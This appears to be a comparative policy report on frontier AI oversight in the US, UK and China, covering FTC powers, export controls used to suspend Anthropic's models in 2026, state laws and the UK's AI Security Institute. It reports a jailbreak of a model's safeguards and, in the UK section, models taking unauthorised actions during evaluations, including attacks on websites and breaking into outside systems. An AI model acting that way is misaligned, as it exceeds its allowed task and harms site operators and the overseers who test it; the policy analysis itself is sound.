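The FTC can apply its authority over deceptive and unfair practices to AI companies. A company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it may have deceived its customers, and the FTC can act on that without knowing how dangerous the model is. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This is hard to prove for a model that has not been released. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it.

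The export bureau can act before harm occurs, but its procedures concern who receives a technology and where. Its officials have more practice tracing chip shipments than judging whether a chatbot's safeguards work.

### The reporting duty of 2023

An earlier attempt to oversee frontier models had also centred on the export bureau. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models, how they protected those models and how the models had performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations for most models and 10<sup>23</sup> for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

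The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president direct industry towards national defence. Officials had long used it to survey manufacturers about their capacity to supply the armed forces, and the export bureau ran many of those surveys. The Biden administration treated AI development as another industry the government needed information about. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

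Critics argued that Congress had not meant the Act to support continuing oversight of a civilian technology. The duty also rested on a survey power, which only let officials collect information. If a test result alarmed them, they would have needed another law to stop the release.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the bureau had made the rule final. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and few companies or officials had invested much in it, so the path dependence Pierson describes had little time to develop. The order's opponents also did not need votes in Congress, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order alone.

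### The voluntary order of June 2026

The current federal policy on testing is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives to the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order set the limit at 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

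The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work among agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

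The Commerce Department is only consulted, through CAISI's parent institute, so CAISI is not in charge of the main federal scheme for testing frontier models. The NSA was a natural choice for a classified test of hacking ability because it has studied cyberattacks for decades. But the threshold covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. This narrow scope may result as much from officials' alarm when Anthropic's Mythos found software flaws as from the NSA's expertise.

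The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, secured this limit because he feared licensing would let the biggest laboratories capture their regulator.

The clause prevents officials from treating its own section as a source of licensing power, but it does not ban licensing altogether. Another section preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law, so the Commerce Department kept its power to license exports. It used that power against an AI model ten days later.

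### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass, or "jailbreak", Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An administration official told Axios that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and turned to export controls when that failed.

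At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The copy that Bloomberg saw threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer that later sued the government.

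Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

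In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gave no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.

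### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic had refused, and the export order was a reluctant last resort.

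Anthropic disputed almost all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and says the flaws it found were minor and already known. A later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

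The company ran those comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in calling the danger small, but it had some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government did not publish the evidence behind its order, so outsiders could not check its view of the jailbreak in the same way.

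The two sides also disagree less about the facts than their language suggests, since both accept that someone bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic argues that nobody can make a model immune to jailbreaks, and that a regulator should ask how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department had published a scale for measuring this. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the shutdown. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

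Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. If so, officials reversed themselves within three days. The federal experts who examined the model had no power to approve or stop it, and the department that could stop it was not required to wait for their opinion.

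### What officials feared and what the law covered

Export controls restrict who may receive a product, but the reported fear was about weak safeguards in the product itself, which would be as useful to a criminal in the United States as to a spy abroad. The letter also covered a different group of people from the regulation it relied on, and in practice it affected a third group.

| | Who it covers |
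|---|---|
| The reported concern | Anyone able to bypass Fable's safeguards |
| The regulation cited | Military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia |
| The order | Every foreign person in the world |
| The shutdown | Every user |

If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American users, including any who knew the jailbreak, could have kept using Fable with its safeguards unchanged, while a Canadian hospital using it to find flaws in its own network would have lost access. The rules don't count lawful permanent residents as "foreign persons", but the order still affected some of Anthropic's own engineers, whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

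In his letter, Lutnick gave a reason better suited to export controls. He cited the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, but that does not explain why he also barred people from every other country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

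Lawyers also doubted whether using a model over the internet is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule clearly covers an engineer who shows secret blueprints to a foreign colleague, and it probably covers Anthropic's foreign staff who handle model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whether it covers customers is less certain, because they type questions to the model without ever seeing the weights.

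The export bureau's own past opinions count against the order. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that remote access to software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau the power to regulate remote access. Lawmakers would have had little reason to pass the bill if they thought the bureau already had that power.

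The government could argue that access might eventually give away the technology, because a rival can question a model many thousands of times and train its own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests instead that some of a model's answers could count as technology if they contained what someone needs to build a controlled cyber weapon. That would support a control on dangerous answers. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers to justify blocking all foreign use, and the two sides disagreed about whether the filters could.

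No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for his legal basis, his evidence and his criteria for lifting the controls. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked whether he had followed the consultation procedure that the 2018 export law requires for emerging technologies.

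### Export control as a case of conversion

The order is an example of conversion, the reuse of an old rule for a new purpose. The Commerce Department had the wide discretion and weak opponents that Mahoney and Thelen associate with conversion. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Defenders of the older reading of the rule could only write letters and file lawsuits, and both were slower than the order.

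The sequence of events supports the institutional explanation. The administration wanted to stop the release, but it had just disclaimed licensing and had no statute on unsafe models. It first asked for a voluntary pause, and when that failed it used a power that a department already held. Export law then shaped the solution. The first exemption was a list of approved recipients, as is normal in export licensing. It freed Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, before the public version, Fable, because officials could name the users of Mythos 5 but not the millions who might use Fable.

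Institutional structure can explain why officials used an export control once they had decided to act, but not why they acted against Anthropic alone. Politics explains that better. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had collapsed months earlier, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the president and the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from dealing with it. The court called the record behind those actions "slim". Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities.

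Hostility is a less complete explanation given how officials treated OpenAI. At the end of June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials seem to have wanted limited early access from both companies. OpenAI agreed, so officials did not need a legal power.

The order led to a safety change that an export licence could not easily have specified. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and computing power for government research. Commerce obtained these concessions quickly by bargaining while two valuable products were offline. But this approach gives other developers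 no standard to follow, and the customers who lost access for 18 days had no part in the talks.

In Europe, the Commission would have needed to evaluate Fable before ordering Anthropic to reduce the risk. The American government acted within days, without publishing any test. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that sets clear and fair procedures.

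### An accord, an investigation and a task force

After the OpenAI incident in July, the administration again preferred agreements to rules. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A signatory that breaks it faces no legal penalty. However, the FTC might have grounds for a deception case if a company publicly promises an outside audit and does not get one.

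An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the FTC was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, and Axios reported that the work had begun weeks earlier. The FTC has questioned companies about their practices for more than a century, and this investigation applies the same procedure to AI. In September 2025 it had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they tested chatbots that act as companions for children. The investigation does not establish that any company broke the law.

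On 4 October the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

The group has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on what the government's role should be. It will also review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and how they could respond with powers they already have, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). That review is close to a search for other existing powers that officials could apply to AI.

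The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that the announcement gave the force no powers of its own. It is a coordinating group, not a regulator. Of its four leaders, only Ferguson heads an agency that ordinarily enforces rules against companies. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, even though it contains both CAISI and the export bureau. Kupor's presence may matter more than it seems, because the June order directed his office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, whom any federal testing programme would need.

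Clayton has said that he expects oversight to develop through discussion, and he compared it with the risk models that banks worked out with the Federal Reserve and his former agency. The comparison is partly encouraging because financial supervisors examine firms' models closely. But those supervisors have statutory powers to enter, inspect and penalise, and Clayton's group has none of these.

Ferguson's two roles could also conflict. His agency, the FTC, is investigating AI companies, while the force he helps to lead reports to President Trump, who has signed an accord with several of them. Trump had already removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. An assessor should therefore judge the FTC by whether it brings a case that the White House would dislike, rather than by its formal independence.

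### State laws and the offices that received them

States have general powers to protect their residents, so their legislatures did not need to stretch an export law to cover AI. But no state had an agency for frontier AI, so legislatures had to decide who would receive the reports and enforce the duties.

California first considered creating a new regulatory body. Early versions of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a division for frontier models, but the final version had only a smaller board. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how people used them. Since the cost of a new body was not his main objection, the veto is poor evidence that a lack of regulatory capacity led to the bill's failure.

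Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and relies on offices that California already had. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

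An emergency office can take an urgent call at any hour and alert other agencies. SB 53 suits that office because the officials' role under the law is to receive warnings, pass them on and publish an anonymised summary each year. The office has no tradition of examining a company's products, and SB 53 gives it no right to test a model. If a developer decides that an event is not a critical incident, the office may never hear of it. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who report dangers.

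The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division, much as in California. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that instead created an office inside the Department of Financial Services to receive them.

That department supervises banks and insurers. It registers and licenses companies, writes detailed rules, examines firms and charges the industry for its supervision. The amended act follows this pattern by requiring developers to register, allowing the new office to make rules and publish annual reports, and letting the department recover the office's costs from developers. WXXI News reported that registration was due to start in November 2026, before the main duties take effect in January. Unlike California's law, which provides a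 place to send warnings, New York's begins to establish a permanent supervisor.

The law's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is weak evidence of the department's influence. It matches the department's existing rule for cyberattacks on banks and insurers, but it was in the earlier version of the law, before the department had any part in it. Registration and fees are stronger evidence because they were added when the department was given its role. Even then, Hochul may have chosen the department because she already wanted a supervisor of that kind.

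Neither office has yet shown that it can judge a safety framework, but New York's is better placed to do so because it has a way to pay for specialists. Penalties are small in both states. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas the EU could fine OpenAI several hundred million dollars. For companies of OpenAI's size, lawsuits and bad publicity will probably matter more than the state penalties.

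Illinois instead dealt with the shortage of public testers by requiring annual audits under SB 315, which leave most of the technical work to private specialists. This spares the state the cost of a laboratory, but an auditor whom the developer selects and pays has a reason to be lenient. The state still needs someone who can recognise a poor audit.

Two California bills from 2025 proposed ways to supervise such private checkers. Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, AI auditors would have to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency, which would publish their details and take complaints about misconduct. Keeping this register would be a simple task for an administrative department, which would not need to repeat the audits. SB 813, in its original form, went further by having the attorney general approve private organisations that certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain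 a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would reward developers for accepting outside checks, but a law office would have to decide which private bodies understood AI safety well enough to confer legal protection.

California and New York, like most of the EU countries that Parisini and Dervishaj studied, gave the new work to existing bodies. This still left them considerable freedom in choosing which body to use. New York had at least two suitable departments and reconsidered its choice between them, which determined whether developers would deal with an office that handles emergencies or one that supervises companies.

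### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration sees these laws as a burden on an industry that should face one national policy. It first sought help from Congress, where Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July.

In December 2025 the president turned to federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. His order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over these laws, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also told the FTC to explain when the federal law against deception overrides state rules that require AI systems to change truthful answers. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* presents the June 2026 order as building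 on this one, although the June order has no clause on overriding state law.

These measures use real powers, but each has a limit that the president cannot remove. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an Act of Congress. The administration can attach conditions to grants only as far as Congress allowed when it provided the money. The FTC can interpret its own statute, but that part of the order does little against state frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident has little to do with altering truthful answers.

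The lack of a federal safety statute makes it harder for the administration to override state laws, because federal law prevails most clearly when Congress has regulated the subject or expressly barred the states from doing so. Washington's refusal to regulate has therefore left the states more room. SB 53 also allows for a future federal scheme by letting California accept incident reports made under federal rules at least as strict as its own.

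A new Congress could pass a law that creates federal duties and cancels the state ones. Its effect on safety would depend on which office administered those duties. If Congress chose CAISI but gave it no power to compel developers, another voluntary federal arrangement would replace New York's 72-hour legal deadline.

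## The United Kingdom: expert testing without compulsory powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot make a developer submit a model for testing. It is roughly what Congress would create if it put CAISI in charge of frontier AI without giving it new powers. But AISI's budget is several times CAISI's, so it is a fairer test than CAISI of how much expertise can achieve without compulsion.

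### Regulation where AI is used

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that rejected a new AI regulator or statute. Instead, existing regulators would apply five general principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields. The government said it wanted to be flexible and agile and to encourage innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The policy also made sensible use of regulators' existing knowledge, since a medicines regulator is better able than a general AI agency to judge software that recommends a dose.

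Under this system, a regulator usually becomes responsible when someone uses a model for an activity it already oversees. For example, if a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises the bank, and the Equality Act applies if the model rejects applicants because of their race. But no regulator supervises the developer's decisions about which dangers to test for, how to contain the model during tests and whether to release it. Data protection law is a partial exception because it covers personal data used in training, but it does not help anyone find out whether a model can attack computers.

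After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said it was monitoring developments, according to ITPro's *Reports*. No British regulator had the job of checking how the companies contained their models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* states more generally that regulators can neither test a system before its release nor prevent the release.

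### The sector regulators

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Their main complaint is a lack of funding. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut.

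The regulators told the committee that existing equality law largely covered discrimination by AI, but that they lacked the capacity to enforce it. The ICO also said that AI's privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. But an earlier legal analysis by the data rights agency AWO, reported by Computer Weekly, found that data-protection and equality law often fail to protect people or give them an effective remedy. More money would help regulators deal with a biased hiring tool, but it would not let any of them examine an unreleased model.

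The shortage of expertise predates the white paper. For *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and found that their readiness for AI varied widely. The researchers recommended a shared hub of specialists, since few regulators could hire enough of their own. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million for AI skills and tools, an amount the Commons science committee called clearly insufficient.

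The ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) share some of their knowledge through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, founded in 2020. Joint teams study subjects such as algorithms and encryption, but the forum cannot give orders to companies. Elizabeth Denham, then the outgoing information commissioner, wanted legal routes for regulators to share information, along with compulsory audits, so that large companies could not play one regulator off against another. Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* suggests giving the forum a statutory basis under a central AI body.

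In late 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain. All four of the forum's members issued statements, and the CMA announced that Meta had made its terms fairer to consumers, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Meta had good reason to cooperate, because the CMA can itself rule that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But consumer law governs how a company treats its customers, so it would not let the CMA delay a model's release because the model was good at hacking.

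### An institute inside a ministry

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched AISI in November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. The institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could not make effective AI policy without a better understanding of the technology. The institute was meant to give ministers and foreign governments that understanding, and to develop technical tools that regulators might use.

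AISI is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its work without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A reorganisation in July 2026 abolished its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works in both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department, and attends Cabinet, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). This gives AISI a more direct route to the prime minister without making it more independent of him.

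The government allotted AISI £240 million in 2025, and AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's. AISI receives nearly four times as much as the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces a law covering the whole economy.

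Much of the money pays for specialists whom a ministry would normally struggle to hire. AISI's early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. It advertised jobs that year at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, including a technical allowance that roughly doubled the ordinary civil-service salary for the most senior posts. AI companies can still pay much more, but AISI has more freedom to set pay than the EU's pay scales give the AI Office.

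### Access by permission

Developers first promised AISI voluntary access to unreleased models at the Bletchley summit, but in 2024 the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get them. By August 2026 access was much better. Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the United States to see almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

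Within weeks, AISI lost some of that access. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first, although it had given American bodies access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

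Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an American official described this as existing policy for "every new frontier model". Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

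AISI had no legal power to compel access. When a company refuses access, the institute can try to persuade it, ask ministers to intervene or report the refusal to Parliament. It can also test a public model after its release, as any customer could, but not one that the company offers only to selected partners.

The White House reinstated UK access after lobbying by the minister, Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, which cites The Telegraph. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

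A British statute might not have prevented the interruption. It could authorise fines for a company that refused a test or bar its model from the British market, but, like the EU's right to test models, it could not overrule the American government. Compulsory powers would be more useful against a developer that was free to cooperate and chose not to.

### What the tests achieved

AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on two years of tests. It reported how long AISI's testers took to find "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes in an earlier generation of models to several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers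 could still bypass every system they tested, and protection varied between companies. The figures show that some safeguards improved, but not how much of the improvement was due to AISI.

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations, including attacks on websites, according to Reporter.gr. AISI calls it "cheating" when a model goes beyond its task or breaks the rules. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), AISI's research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

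Developers have acted on some of AISI's private findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute's work on the company's safeguards against biological misuse had led to engineering fixes and further training of its filters. Narayan also said that AISI worked with developers to find weaknesses and fix them before wide use. The companies made these changes voluntarily. None of them has publicly attributed a delayed or cancelled release in 2026 to an AISI test, although some decisions may have stayed private.

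AISI's influence on ministers is easier to see. On 30 November it published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter to senior MPs the same day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This is close to what AISI's founders intended, but even ministers who believe the warning have no legal power to stop a developer from releasing such a system.

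### The bill that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After it won the election that July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, said ministers would seek to establish suitable legislation, but no bill followed. In its response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government promised only to "set out its approach on AI regulation", according to written evidence from Handley Gill.

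By February 2026 ministers were defending the existing law. The AI minister argued before the human rights committee that the same legal responsibilities applied whether or not a product used AI, according to the UK Parliament transcript. He said AISI complemented the regulators because it understood models before they were deployed. After the summer's incidents, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if it became the best way to protect the public.

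On 14 September the committee called for a dedicated AI bill and a single statutory regulator. Its proposals would require everyone who designs, develops or uses an AI system to take reasonable care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, and high-risk systems could need approval before release, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The regulator could also set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

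The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, also introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by a system's ability to get around or disable human authorities. Parliament listed it for debate on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that it would make little progress without government support.

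Ministers chose instead to work through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. It requires essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. In October Narayan promised amendments on identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Adding AI incidents to a cyber law is layering, and is quicker than creating a regulator. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, pointed out that the duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to AI companies, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. If so, a developer whose model escaped during a test could still decide whether to tell the authorities.

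On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed its own AI safety and security bill for the next parliamentary session. The government missed its 14 November deadline for answering the human rights committee. When it replied, it committed to none of the main proposals and said it would keep the law under review, according to Society for Computers & Law. The plans 10 Downing Street published on 1 December relied on voluntary cooperation and an international agreement in 2027, and did not mention a frontier AI bill.

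### Waiting or legislating

The government's case for waiting is that rules tied to uses can adapt as models change, while a broad statute might become outdated or discourage investment. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), three lawyers at the firm Brabners, argue in *AI & Human Rights* that a single regulator might lack knowledge of particular industries, and that developers update AI products too often for anyone to treat a release as final. The regulators told the human rights committee that they would prefer a coordinating body. They had an interest in keeping their responsibilities, but their point about specialist knowledge is still good.

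These objections are stronger against the human rights committee's broad regulator than against a narrow law on frontier models. Only a few companies develop such models, and knowing how a hospital uses a chatbot does not help judge whether a developer has contained a frontier model. A law could require those companies to report incidents and give AISI access without changing the other regulators' work. The argument that voluntary access works well enough has also weakened since September.

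The two committees propose different roles for AISI. The human rights committee wants to put the institute on a statutory basis. The business committee would leave enforcement to its proposed regulator, with AISI providing technical evidence and ministers deciding which risks are acceptable, according to Society for Computers & Law. Separating testing from enforcement could protect AISI's working relationships, since a developer may be less open with testers who can also punish it. But the developer would still know that the regulator might act on AISI's findings. A separate regulator would also need enough technical staff to challenge those findings, and would probably have to recruit them from the same small group of specialists that AISI relies on.

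## China: safety rules built on content control

Unlike Britain's AISI, China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot from the public until its provider passes a security assessment. But the assessment mostly checks for banned or unfair content, and the Chinese institutes that test models for dangerous capabilities cannot stop a release.

### The regulator, the ministries and the laboratories

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees online information, recommendation algorithms and data security. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A party commission sits above the CAC and gives it a direct route to the top leadership.

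Several ministries have their own interest in AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and helps set its technical standards, the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and the police ministry enforces network security. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, coordinates investment. All four joined the CAC and two other bodies in issuing the 2023 rules on generative AI, which bind companies (cited in Cheng and Lim, 2025, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*). But the CAC runs the main procedure under these rules.

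TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes standards and guidance, often under the CAC's direction, but cannot bind anyone by itself. A standard that is only recommended can still matter a great deal if a company has to meet it to get through the CAC's procedure.

Most of China's known expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities is in research institutes. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such institute, the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), evaluated fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two as high risk. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a suite of tests for frontier risks. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's nearest counterpart to AISI, is a network of such institutes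 and does no testing itself.

### From algorithm filing to clearance before release

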